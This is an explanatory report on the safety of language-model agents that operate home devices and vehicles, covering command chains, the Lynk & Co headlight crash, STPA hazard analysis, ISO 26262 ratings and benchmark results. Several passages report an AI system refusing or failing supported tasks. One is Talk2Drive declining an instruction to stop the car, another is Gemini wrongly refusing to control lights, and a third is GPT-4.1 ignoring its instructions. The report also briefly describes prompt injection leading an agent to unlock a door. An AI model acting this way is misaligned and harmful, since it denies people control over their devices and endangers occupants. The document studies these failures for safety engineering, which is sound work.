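# Language-model agents that operate home devices and vehicles: safety requirements, testing and certification

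## How a language model comes to operate a lock, a heater or a car

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software, with or without a person asking each time. In homes, these agents switch lights, set thermostats and turn locks. In cars, they adjust cabin settings, and in some research and commercial systems they influence the driving. The model only writes text. Other software turns part of that text into a command, which passes through several more programs before it reaches an actuator (a part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor or a heating element), and safety depends on every one of these steps.

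### From the microphone to the bolt

Suppose someone says "lock the front door and turn the bathroom heater down". Home Assistant, open-source software that runs as a hub in the house, is a useful example because its developers publish how each step of handling such a request works. A hub is the controller, local or in the cloud, that passes commands to devices.

Speech recognition first turns the sound into text. The later steps receive only the text, so if the recogniser transcribes "down" as "up", they cannot check the word against the sound.

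The hub can handle some sentences without a language model. According to *Anthropic*, Home Assistant's manual page for connecting Claude models, the hub first compares each sentence with fixed phrases that the household has set up. If one matches, the hub carries out the stored response without sending the sentence to the model. The hub skips this check when the person is answering a follow-up question from the model or when an automation calls the model directly. Home Assistant also has an older assistant without a language model, which its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes as limited to a predetermined list, mostly of home-control commands. A tester can work through such a list, but nobody can list everything that people might say to a language model or everything it might do in reply.

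If the request matches no fixed phrase, the hub sends it to the model along with standing instructions, descriptions of the devices the owner has made available, and a list of tools the model may use. For models that run on a computer in the house, Home Assistant limits this input to 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) by default, and the device descriptions count toward that limit. The model has no other information about the house, so if the owner has given two heaters nearly the same name, it may select the wrong one.

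The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for instance "set temperature, bathroom, 18". According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the hub then checks the arguments against a schema, which lists the parameters and the kind of value each one takes. A schema that expects a number will reject "cosy", but it will accept 30 degrees for a baby's room if 30 is a permitted number, because it checks only the form of the arguments. When a tool fails, the hub returns an error to the model, which can try something else, so the command that reaches the heater may not be the first one the model tried. Home Assistant's sample code allows up to ten rounds of this exchange per request.

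Each tool can also carry labels that describe it as, for instance, read-only or destructive. An unlabelled tool counts as the least safe kind, which is a sensible default. But the labels only inform the model's choice of when to call a tool, so a hard limit has to come from elsewhere. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that the hub also converts household scripts into tools that the model can call directly, and that the model depends on the owner's written description to know what each script is for. For example, one call to a "goodnight" script might lock three doors and switch off the heating.

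Then the hub passes the command to the lock, where a small processor runs the maker's own software. This software is the last point at which the command can be refused. A well-designed lock, for example, will report a jammed bolt instead of forcing it. The spoken reply comes from the model and can be wrong. Home Assistant's troubleshooting notes for Claude include a case in which the model produced a reply that it would operate a device but did not operate it, which can happen when a limit on output length cuts the answer short. The spoken reply is therefore weak evidence that the door is locked, and the state the lock reports is better evidence.

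Amazon's and Google's assistants add more models and companies to the chain. Amazon's *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (2023) describes a design in which device makers supply descriptions of their programming interfaces, and Alexa chooses a provider and makes the calls based on the user, the device and the conversation so far. Amazon's later launch post for Alexa+, the language-model version of the assistant, adds a router that balances accuracy against speed by assigning each request to one of several models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. In the post, Amazon acknowledges that language models often answer the same question differently, which is unacceptable for controlling devices in a home. Amazon addresses this by grounding the model's answers in outside data, but the post includes no measurement of how well that works. Amazon also provides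 a toolkit that generates most of a product's smart-home integration in hours from documentation the device maker uploads or a description in ordinary language, so an error could enter the system before a customer gives any command.

Google (2026) reports that an April 2026 update took up to 1.5 seconds off commands to lights and plugs, which gives some idea of the delay. Google drafts these release notes with help from its Gemini model and warns that they may need correcting. An update in May reduced unintended refusals, in which Gemini wrongly responded that it could not do a supported task such as controlling the lights. Google also moved the whole service to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, in May. This changed the component that interprets every request while the speakers, heaters and locks stayed the same, so a test done in April no longer described the system in use in June.

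### Matter

Many newer products use Matter for communication between hub and device. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it the global industry standard for smart-home communication in *SimuHome*, for which they built a simulated home on Matter to test language-model agents. A Matter device has one or more endpoints, each with its own function. An endpoint contains clusters, which are groups of related features such as on/off control. A cluster holds attributes, which are current values such as the fan speed, and accepts commands that change them. The device's own rules also apply, so an air conditioner's power has to be on before its fan speed can change. Matter thus gives the hub and the lock a shared vocabulary and screens out some impossible requests. Another part of the system has to judge whether a request is wise, such as one to run a heater in an empty house at three in the morning.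 Some devices don't use Matter. Google's notes list Matter products, products certified for Google Home and Google's own Nest line as separate kinds that an owner may have to set up.

### The chain in a car

A car has the same links under other names. The vehicle gateway takes the place of the hub, passing or blocking messages between the systems that run the screen and speakers and the networks that serve the doors, steering and brakes. Behind the gateway, each function has a controller with its own rules. A door controller, for example, can block a command to release a latch at speed. Delay matters more in a car than in a home, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in a second.

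Research systems can have fewer checks than this. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines Talk2Drive, an open-source project for driving by voice. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the driver's words, and a language model interprets them using a prompt written for the scenario, such as a motorway or a car park. Software then converts the model's answer into a shell command, a line of text that a computer executes, which controls the vehicle. The path the paper outlines has no stage comparable to Home Assistant's schema and no independent check that the manoeuvre is safe. Feakins and colleagues say it remains unclear how a safety monitor would operate.

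Carmakers usually get the language model from an AI laboratory that trained it for general use, and they have no control over the data or the training. Safety engineers in the industry are used to following a machine-learning component from data collection to final testing. With a bought-in language model, they can only test the model's responses and put controls around it, so they know least about the step that interprets the request.

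### Three jobs that a model can have

Talk of "AI in the car" runs together arrangements that need quite different evidence.

In one arrangement, the model is an assistant that sets device functions such as cabin temperature, music or a destination. Every home product in this section works this way. So does a robotaxi's passenger assistant, if it can change cabin settings but can't affect how the vehicle drives. The list of actions is finite, so someone can consider what each one could do at the worst moment.

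In another arrangement, the model turns speech into instructions for a driving system. "Turn right here" becomes a target or a small program, which other software uses to steer the car. If that software checks the gaps in traffic itself and can reject the instruction, a bad instruction may lead to nothing worse than a missed turning. In Talk2Drive, the model's output goes on to control the vehicle, which leaves far less room for error.

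The last arrangement is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and language and directly outputs movements or driving actions, such as a path or a steering angle. Because there is no separate spoken command to inspect along the way, any check has to examine the movement.

Feakins and colleagues survey the use of language models in vehicles. They consider voice recognition for infotainment well established in both industry and research. They also cite trials in which a model explains why an automated car is turning but does not control the car. For control, they find mostly exploratory technical work, along with proposals for proprietary systems and statements of intent from carmakers. They add that because driving is continuous, it is unclear whether a language model will interpret the scene consistently from one moment to the next, a concern that hardly applies to a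 thermostat. In their reading, existing standards give engineers no guidance on how to respond to this problem.

That survey does not settle where vision-language-action models fit. Li Auto and XPeng, two Chinese carmakers, have marketed driver assistance under that label since 2025, but readers cannot tell from the label alone how much the language part contributes to driving decisions.

### What people can buy in late 2026

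The household assistants are now ordinary consumer products, though several are still officially in early access. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists twenty countries and ten languages for its early-access programme. Home control costs nothing extra. Owners can currently choose whether to join, but the switch applies to everyone in the household and cannot be undone, and devices that become compatible later switch automatically. *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it will retire the older Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027. After that date, voice requests to Google speakers will go to a language model.

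Not everyone thinks Gemini is ready to replace Google Assistant. Android Planet's *De Google Assistent verdwijnt nu echt van je Google-speaker*, a Dutch review of the change, found Gemini slower than Assistant at simple tasks. Varied wording also sometimes confused it, which was less of a problem with the old preprogrammed commands. The review also reported that a recent update makes Gemini ask for clarification, instead of improvising, when it has not fully understood a request. This may turn out to be one of the product's more useful safety features when it operates a lock or a heater.

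Alexa+ is free for Amazon Prime members, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). Business Standard's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access* reports that the Indian version controls devices from local brands and understands speech that mixes Hindi and English in one sentence. Alexa+ launched in Japan on 29 October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). When Amazon (2026) announced its autumn devices, it claimed "hundreds of millions of customers" for the new Alexa experiences. That is the company's own count and it covers every use, including recipes and music, so the number of people who let the model operate their locks must be smaller. The new Echo Dot, at $99.99, has a built-in hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats out of the box.

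Home Assistant lets the owner choose the model and run it on hardware in the house. The owner also decides which devices the model can access, and only administrators get wider access.

### Where the home meets the car

A home and a car can become linked, usually through a shared account, even if no one designed them as one system. The owner signs in to one company's service from inside another's, after which the two companies' servers can exchange requests. Google's home platform already works this way with outside device makers, and its 2026 notes list expired partner links as a reason devices appear offline. An owner can link a carmaker's account by the same method, so that an instruction such as "heat the house when I leave work" goes from the car to the boiler.

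Automations connect a model to devices less directly. Since May 2026, Google has let owners describe an event in plain language and have other devices in the home respond when a camera detects it. Google's suggestions include "Red BMW enters driveway" and "Car door left open". The car sends no message; a model judges from the camera's images whether the event has occurred. A stranger's red BMW could therefore trigger an automation meant for the family's car. This matters little if the automation turns on a porch light, but if it opens the garage, the stranger can get in.

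Home Assistant also offers its tools directly to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for finding and calling tools. An agent running in a phone or a car could in principle use the same tools as the speaker in the kitchen.

### Hazard, risk and the kinds of safety

Engineers use a handful of words for what can go wrong along these chains, and everyday speech blurs them.

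| Term | Meaning | In a home | In a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | A heater runs beside a curtain | The car steers later than it should |
| Risk | How likely the harm is, combined with how severe it would be | Higher if the family is asleep upstairs than if someone is in the room | Higher on a motorway than at walking pace in a car park |
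| Functional safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk caused by faults in hardware or software | A relay sticks and the heater ignores "off" | A failed sensor feeds a false angle to the steering |
| Safety of the intended functionality | Freedom from unacceptable risk when nothing is broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, or people misuse it in foreseeable ways | The model takes "make it warmer in here" to mean the wrong room | The model declines an instruction to stop, as one did when Feakins and colleagues tried Talk2Drive |
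| Security | Protection against deliberate interference | An outsider's text leads the agent to unlock a door | A thief takes over the owner's account and opens the car |

A single event can belong to more than one row. Suppose the bathroom heater from the beginning runs all night and starts a fire. A relay may have welded shut, or the model may have misread the request or followed a hostile instruction on a web page, which is called prompt injection. Home Assistant's Claude connection, for example, can search the web as well as operate devices if the owner turns both on. Each cause takes different evidence to rule out. A laboratory can measure how often relays fail. Misreadings require trials over many phrasings and many homes, and prompt injection requires testers who deliberately attempt it.

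ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, and Feakins and colleagues discuss late answers under it. They take the question of whether the model does what people intend from ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which covers that question in only a few short sections. That is little coverage for the most common worry about language models, which is that a model will do the wrong thing, such as picking the wrong heater, without malfunctioning in the engineering sense.

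## Which commands are dangerous, and in what circumstances

Switching off the headlights is harmless in a parked car but dangerous at speed on an unlit road, so a list of forbidden commands cannot block the dangerous case without also blocking the harmless one. The presentation *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of opening a train's doors. Passengers need the doors to open when the train is at a platform, but they could fall if the doors open while the train is moving or stopped out of line with the platform. A safety requirement for a language-model agent therefore has to specify both a command and a situation, and most of the effort goes into identifying the situations.

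### The Lynk & Co headlight crash

On the night of 25 February 2026, the owner of a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, was driving fast on an unlit highway in China and asked the car's voice assistant to turn off the reading light. The headlights went out too. The driver asked the assistant to turn them back on, but according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, it replied that the "operation could not be completed". The car then hit a barrier.

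Press accounts differ on some details. Internet Info Agency's *Lynk & Co Z20 Headlight Glitch Causes Crash; Emergency OTA Fix Deployed* (2026) says the crash happened in the early hours and that the panicked driver could not restore the lights in time. A later report from the agency gives the request as "turn off all reading lights", which the car interpreted as all the vehicle's lights, and another says that nobody reported injuries. The main facts are unusually firm for a story of this kind because, as Ismail (2026) points out in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, there is both a dashcam recording of the crash and a confirmation from the maker.

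Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, gave that confirmation the next evening. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that he apologised and announced a software update, which the company had already sent to cars over the air. With the update, while the car is moving, drivers can turn the headlights off only by hand.

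Nobody has publicly identified the software that misread the request. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), industry expert Zhang Xiang blamed voice recognition and control logic. He saw the crash as a stage in the development of intelligent cars, not a failure of product quality. His view of product quality is hard to accept, because a car that lets its assistant turn off the headlights at highway speed has a design weakness whichever program misheard the driver. Some of the coverage refers to AI, but none of it shows that a large language model made the error, so the crash is not evidence of how often such models misread people. It does show that a misread request can lead to a crash when no safeguard stops the car from turning off its headlights.

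Owners of other cars then tried similar commands. Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) reports that Zeekr cars and the Deepal S05 switched off their headlights while moving in response to "turn off all lights". Tesla's cars told the driver to park first, Xiaomi's accepted the command only in Park, and XPeng's allowed it only through a shortcut the owner had set up. The report omits the number of attempts and the software versions, so it shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

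Zeekr's customer service told the agency that its cars do not normally support this command while driving, but the owners' experience contradicts this. In the tests Ismail describes, most of the cars blocked a direct request to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague request about all the lights. The software may have checked the wording of the request but not the command sent to the lamps, which would explain both the test results and the owners' experience.

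### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases before a product is on the road. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, built it on the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. Finally, they look for situations in which each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard in the worst-case surroundings.

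A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- A controller gives it when it should not.
- A controller fails to give it when someone needs it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- Its effect lasts too long or stops too soon.

Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete but can be subdivided. A numerical command can also specify too much, too little or the wrong direction, for instance 220 degrees instead of 120. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which must engage after landing and never during a normal take-off.

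The table below applies the four categories to an oven with remote start and to a car's headlights. The entries are examples, and a real analysis would have many more in each cell.

| How the command is unsafe | Remotely started oven | Headlights |
|---|---|---|
| Given | "Start" while a plastic tray is inside and nobody is at home | "Low beam off" while the car is moving on an unlit road |
| Not given | No "off" after the household has gone out | No "low beam on" after the lights have gone out by mistake |
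| Wrong time or order | A "start" sent at noon gets through at midnight, after the connection returns | "Low beam on" comes several seconds after the car enters a dark tunnel |
| Wrong duration | Heating runs for hours past the end of the recipe, or stops while the chicken is still raw inside | Main beam stays on and dazzles an oncoming driver |

The Z20 crash belongs in two of the headlight cells. The car turned the lights off when it should not have, then failed to turn them on when the driver asked. Lynk & Co's announcement covers only the first failure. A rule that blocked every headlight voice command while the car is moving would prevent that failure, but it would also stop a driver from using the voice assistant to correct such a mistake.

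Leveson and Thomas apply the duration category only to commands that continue, such as holding a brake on. If an oven takes separate "start" and "stop" messages, neither message has a duration, so analysts record overheating as a "stop" that came late or never came. Which category they use doesn't matter much, as long as they record the overheating somewhere.

Each entry has to describe the actual situation, not the controller's interpretation of it. "The assistant turns off the low beam while the car is moving in the dark" is a usable entry. "The assistant turns off the low beam because it interpreted the driver's words as a request to do so" mixes the danger with one of its causes. Leaving out the cause is a large practical advantage for language-model agents, because engineers can identify the dangerous result without first explaining why a model chose it. The same entry applies whether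 the speech recogniser makes an error, the model picks the wrong lamp, the driver misspeaks or an outsider plants an instruction.

Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to record an unsafe command even when the design already includes a safeguard against it, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The Zeekr reports illustrate this. An analyst who accepted that voice commands could not turn off the headlights while the car was moving would not have recorded that command, and nobody would then have had a reason to try "turn off all lights".

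After identifying the unsafe commands, analysts look for their causes. A controller may give an unsafe command because its hardware has failed, its decision rule is faulty, another controller sent it a bad instruction, or its information about the world is wrong. The last cause is especially relevant to an agent in a home. An ordinary oven has no sensor to detect a plastic tray inside it, so the hub cannot send the model that information, and a better model would not solve the problem. The maker has to add a camera, require someone to look inside, or not offer remote start.

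Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything those methods found and many more scenarios, often involving software, at much lower cost. They advocate the method, and their handbook refers readers elsewhere for the studies. This section relies only on the more modest claim that the four categories make analysts consider commands that never arrive. People tend to leave those out when they list dangerous commands from memory.

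### How strong the protection has to be

STPA produces a long list of hazards but does not rank them. For cars, engineers rank them using ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) sets out the standard's concept phase, in which engineers combine a hazard with a driving situation to get a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, an automotive consultancy, gives the example of lights that fail on a dark, winding country road. They then rate the event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often cars are in that situation) and controllability (whether the driver or others can still avoid the harm).

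| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (not used) | More than 10% of operating time | (not used) |

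Each scale also has a zero, and a zero on any of them means that the event needs no integrity level. Otherwise the standard gives the level in a lookup table, which a simple sum reproduces:

severity + exposure + controllability = 10 → D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A

Level D is the most demanding. A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. One step on any of the three scales moves the result by one level.

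AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that develops common vehicle software standards, rates the total loss of low-beam headlights at level B in its worked example of a headlight controller, *Safety Use Case Example* (2025), because the driver could lose control, leave the road and hit something. AUTOSAR counts the loss as a risk only in poor visibility, such as night or fog, and considers a curvy, unlit rural road the most critical case. Losing one of the two lamps does not lead directly to a hazardous situation, but AUTOSAR still includes it in the safety concept as a hidden fault.

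AUTOSAR does not publish the three separate ratings, so these figures are only illustrative. A car that leaves the road at speed can kill its occupants, so severity is 3. If driving on unlit roads at night makes up 1% to 10% of operating time, exposure is 3. If most drivers would brake in a straight line or reach for a light switch in time, controllability is 2. The total is 8, or level B, matching AUTOSAR's result.

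The same event could be rated higher in a car like the Z20. Auto.cz's *Pozor na to, co v autě říkáte*, a Czech account of the crash, says that the car's light controls are in the infotainment system, so there is no separate switch. A driver who has just lost sight of the road has to find the control on a screen or ask the assistant that caused the problem. If fewer than 90% of drivers would manage that in time, the controllability rating rises to 3 and the event moves up to level C. The lamps and the road are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dashboard layout. An analysis of a voice assistant therefore has to include the controls that remain when the assistant fails.

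The ratings involve judgement. A team that estimated unlit night driving at less than 1% of operating time would lower exposure to 2 and the level by one step. A team considering a country with few street lights might rate exposure higher. An assessor should read the reasons for each rating before relying on the letter.

The danger of a driving function depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, published an analysis of a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane. The analysts identified five hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. With a driver who was sure to stay engaged, the hazards were rated at integrity levels from B to D. When the driver might have stopped paying attention, all five were rated D, as was every case with a higher degree of automation. If talking to a language model that helps to steer makes drivers watch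 the road less, the conversation can raise the integrity level that the steering has to meet.

ISO 26262 does not assign an equivalent letter to an oven, but its three ratings are still useful for assessing commands in a home. Remote operation scores badly on controllability. A person who turns on an oven in the kitchen will probably smell burning plastic, but a person who turns it on from a car an hour away has no way to notice it or put out the fire. This is a good reason to treat a remote "start" as a different command from a "start" at the oven door, even if the device receives the same message.

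### When the lamps obey correctly

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, a limit that matters for the Z20. Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment* notes that the standard leaves inadequate functions to ISO 21448. A misunderstood request fits better there. In AUTOSAR's example, the controller must turn the low beam off when it detects that the light switch has moved to "off", and the specification sets no speed condition. If an assistant sends such a controller a correctly formed "off" message at 100 kilometres an hour, the controller will turn the low beam off, and a test for controller faults will find none.

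Arguably, the car as a whole has malfunctioned, because its lights went out without the driver asking. Engineers should analyse the event whichever standard applies, because whatever turned the lights off, the driver loses the same visibility and the severity, exposure and controllability ratings describe the same dark road.

If the assistant can turn off the headlights without another component checking the command, its maker would have to develop it with the rigour that integrity level B or C demands. That is hardly realistic for a bought-in language model whose training the carmaker cannot inspect. If the lighting controller can reject the command, most of that rigour is needed in a small program that engineers can examine line by line. A later section explains how such checks work.

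### From the headlight hazard to two requirements

Under STPA, engineers derive a requirement by rewriting an unsafe command as a prohibition. For example, "the assistant turns off the low beam while the car is moving in the dark" becomes "the assistant must not turn off the low beam while the car is moving in the dark". To test this requirement, a tester still needs to know which part of the car must meet it, what counts as moving or dark, and what to measure.

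The presentation on train doors recommends listing each combination of conditions and deciding for each one whether the command is hazardous. For "low beam off", the car may be moving, standing in traffic or parked, in daylight or in the dark, which makes six combinations. In the dark, turning off the lights is clearly hazardous when the car is moving. It is also hazardous when the car is standing in traffic, because other drivers may not see it. Fog can make both cases hazardous in daylight as well. The command is normally safe in every kind of visibility only when the car is parked.

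Lynk & Co describes its update as applying while the car is in motion, so it would not cover a car waiting at a dark junction. Xiaomi's rule covers that case too, because it lets drivers turn off the headlights by voice only in Park. It relies only on the gear selector, so it still works if the light sensor is dirty. It also stops drivers from turning off the headlights by voice at noon in a traffic jam, but that seems a small loss.

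The headlight case can then yield these two requirements, again as an illustration:

**Requirement 1.** Whenever the car is not in Park and the low beam is on, the lighting controller shall keep it on unless the driver operates the manual light control.

**Requirement 2.** The lighting controller shall turn the low beam on within 500 milliseconds of receiving a request from either the manual control or the voice assistant, at any vehicle speed.

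To test the first requirement, an engineer measures the current through the lamps while asking the assistant to turn them off, using many different wordings. The engineer also sends the "off" message directly to the controller to simulate a mistake by the assistant. This second test is more valuable because the controller accepts only a small number of messages, whereas nobody can try every sentence a driver might say. If the controller rejects the "off" message in every gear except Park, the assistant can't turn the lamps off in those gears, however the driver words the request.

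This requirement is also harder to meet when the manual control is a button on the infotainment screen, because a touch and a voice command may both reach the lighting controller as the same message from the same computer. The controller then cannot apply the rule unless the message reliably shows which of the two it came from. A separate switch with its own wire avoids the problem.

For the second requirement, the engineer turns the lights off at several simulated speeds, sends a request from each source to turn them back on, and times the response. The 500-millisecond limit comes from AUTOSAR, which gives it as the fault tolerance time for the loss of low beam. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in that time. But the 500 milliseconds start only when the controller receives the message. A driver who needs three seconds to notice the darkness and say a sentence has already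 travelled more than 80 metres by then, so safety depends mainly on the first requirement.

AUTOSAR's design also protects against faulty parts. The controller turns on the low beam if the signal from the light switch is faulty for more than 200 milliseconds, and it turns on the daytime running lights if both low-beam bulbs fail for that long, so the car has some light after either fault. An oven should instead default to off, and stop heating when its controller loses the signal.

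A hazard analysis can produce far more than two requirements. From its five lane-centring hazards, the NHTSA study derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones, along with seven example test scenarios, which it describes as a small fraction of what might be needed. The study covered only one function of one generic system. An agent that can control the windows, seats, lights, doors and navigation needs the same analysis for each of them, though many of the commands will turn out to need no special requirements.

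### Commands that are harmless alone

Some hazards do not appear when engineers examine one command at a time. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars that could not be driven off ferries in Washington state. As a sensible precaution against theft, the rental company had fitted each car with a device that disabled it if it moved with the engine off. The devices worked as intended, but the movement of the ferries triggered them and disabled all the cars. The ferries could not move again until enough tow trucks arrived.

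A car with a combustion engine in a garage can produce a much worse result. Starting the engine remotely on a cold morning and closing the garage door are both ordinary commands, but together they can fill the garage with carbon monoxide, a poisonous, odorless gas that may then seep into the house. The carmaker's server records that the engine is running, while the home hub records that the door is shut, so neither system can detect the combination unless someone has connected them.

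The order of commands can also create danger. Suppose the agent finds the garage door open and starts the car's engine, and ten minutes later a routine closes the door, as it does every morning. The door must therefore stay open for as long as the engine runs, not only when it starts. If the door closes, or if the car loses contact with the door sensor, the engine must stop.

A request can also become dangerous without any change in its wording. "Warm up the car" produces no exhaust if the car is electric. If the family replaces it with a petrol car and gives it the same name in the app, following the same request could now poison someone. ISO 26262 is little help here because, according to BSI, the British standards body, it excludes hazards from toxicity unless malfunctioning electronics directly cause them, and in this case the engine starts as requested.

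A different kind of combination is an automation that unlocks the door when the owner's car arrives. It treats the car's arrival as proof that the owner is there, but a thief or a mechanic may be driving. All four STPA categories apply. The door may unlock for the wrong person, or fail to unlock for an owner who comes home in a taxi. It may unlock too early, while the car is still a street away, and stay unlocked too long if the owner drives past. Turning on the porch light when the car arrives has none of these problems, so a cautious design would turn on the light at that point but require better evidence of who is there before unlocking the door.

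In other cases the link between two devices is physical. For example, a home may have a rule that opens a ground-floor window when a room gets too warm. If an agent turns on a heater in that room so the house will be comfortable by evening, the heat triggers the rule, and the open window exposes the empty house to burglars. An engineer who searched the software for a connection between the heater and the window would find nothing, because the heater sends the window no message. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagrams used in STPA do not usually show physical relationships such as how close two components are or how fire spreads. In a home, analysts have to add these relationships by hand, noting which devices change the heat, air, light or sound in each room and which devices respond to those changes.

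These notes also keep the work manageable. Forty commands form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, even ignoring the order of the commands and the state of the house. Most of these combinations involve unrelated commands, so an analyst can concentrate on pairs that affect the same room, air supply or way into the house, and on pairs in which one device responds to something the other changes.

Language-model agents make the problem harder because they can invent new sequences of commands. An engineer can list a household's fixed automations and check them against each other, but an agent asked to "get everything ready for the morning" may combine commands in a way that nobody has used before. It is therefore better for the requirement to name the dangerous condition. "The engine must not run while the garage door is closed" covers every sequence that ends in that condition, including ones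 that no tester has thought of. To enforce this rule, however, the carmaker and the garage-door maker must agree on which product will stop the engine and what should happen when the products cannot communicate.

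## How often agents give wrong or unsafe commands when nobody attacks them

An agent can give a wrong command even when every part works and nobody is interfering with it. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly in simulated homes, by testing whether agents can carry out requests, recognise impossible ones and recognise dangerous ones. For example, a request to start the oven at five o'clock is impossible if the house has no connected oven, and dangerous if there is a plastic tray in the oven. The results show that a model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another, so a high score for carrying out requests is not evidence that the model is safe.

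### Carrying out a request

*HomeBench*, a 2025 collection of about 175,000 test cases, includes requests for one device and for several, and some of the requests contain mistakes. It scores models by comparing their commands with a list of correct ones. The best model got 38% of requests right in the category that mixes valid and invalid instructions for several devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested newer models on 250 requests from that category. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 86.2% without any adjustment. A Grok 4 model from xAI reached 89.9% after software used sample requests to improve its instructions.

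This looks like a huge improvement, but the two studies measure different things. The 38% is a success rate, which counts a request only if every command is right. The Oregon State figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit. F1 combines precision (P, the share of the agent's commands that were correct) with recall (R, the share of the necessary commands that the agent gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

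Suppose a person leaving home asks the agent to lock two doors, close the garage and switch off a heater, and the agent forgets the heater. All three of its commands were correct, so P is 1. It gave three of the four necessary commands, so R is 0.75, and F1 is 0.86. An agent that forgot one command in every such request would therefore have about the same F1 as GPT-5 mini, but its success rate would be zero. GPT-5 mini's errors are surely less regular than this, but the success rate is the better guide for a household because a single forgotten command can leave a heater on.

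*SMH-Bench* (2026) provides success rates for more recent models. Its developers, at the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, used GPT-5 to draft 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and people then checked the tasks. The seven categories are single commands, combined commands, vague requests, automations, conversations over several turns, remembered preferences and questions about the state of the home. To pass a task that involves operating devices, an agent must leave the right devices in the right state and all others unchanged. An agent asked to switch off the heater fails if it also switches off the freezer.

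Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 85.2% of tasks correct when it could look up devices and act step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.6%. All three did worst on automations, such as turning on the hall light whenever a sensor detects motion. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.0% of single commands right but only 64.0% of automations, and GPT-5.4 got 49.3% of automations right. GPT-5.4's score on automations rose to 65.3% when it received a summary of the whole home and answered in one go, because working step by step gives a model more chances to go wrong. How a maker connects a model to a home can matter as much as which model it chooses.

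Models also did worse in larger homes, but the published figures for the drop are hard to reconcile with the overall averages.

Google's home service runs on Gemini 3.1, so SMH-Bench tested something close to a product that people use every day. But Google's speakers have their own tools and instructions, and none of the studies in this section tested the finished product. The newest models they tested date from early 2026. Later models may well do better, but these studies can't show whether they do.

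### Noticing that a request is impossible

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored 0.0% on the invalid multi-device requests in *HomeBench*. That result is dated, but newer models still have trouble with impossible requests.

SimuHome, a simulated Matter home built by Seo and colleagues, tests for this directly. When an agent turns on an air conditioner, the room cools gradually, and other devices change humidity, light and air quality in a similar way. The 600 test episodes cover six kinds of request, with 50 possible and 50 impossible examples of each. If a possible request involves operating a device, the software compares the result with the goal. It also checks that the agent first looked up what was in the room, so a lucky guess does not count. If a request is impossible, the agent must find the reason and explain it to the user, and another language model judges the explanation.

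The table gives the percentage of episodes that two OpenAI models, both from 2025, handled correctly.

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98 | 82 | 100 | 94 |
| Respond to a vague complaint ("it feels sticky") | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 |
| Carry out an explicit command | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
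| Act at a set time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 |
| Act when another device finishes | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 |
| Make two devices finish together | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 |

Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so chance alone can move it by up to about 14 points in either direction. Some of the gaps are much larger. GPT-5.1 recognised all 50 impossible requests to act at a set time but carried out only 30 of the 50 possible ones. With vague complaints, it helped in 80% of the cases where it could but recognised only half of those where it could not.

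GPT-4.1 scored 44% on vague complaints that could be resolved, partly because of how the test was scored. The model often set lights to fade in over two or three seconds, against its instructions, and the software measured the brightness immediately. A person in the room would hardly have noticed the delay. When the software waited three seconds before measuring, the score rose to 62%.

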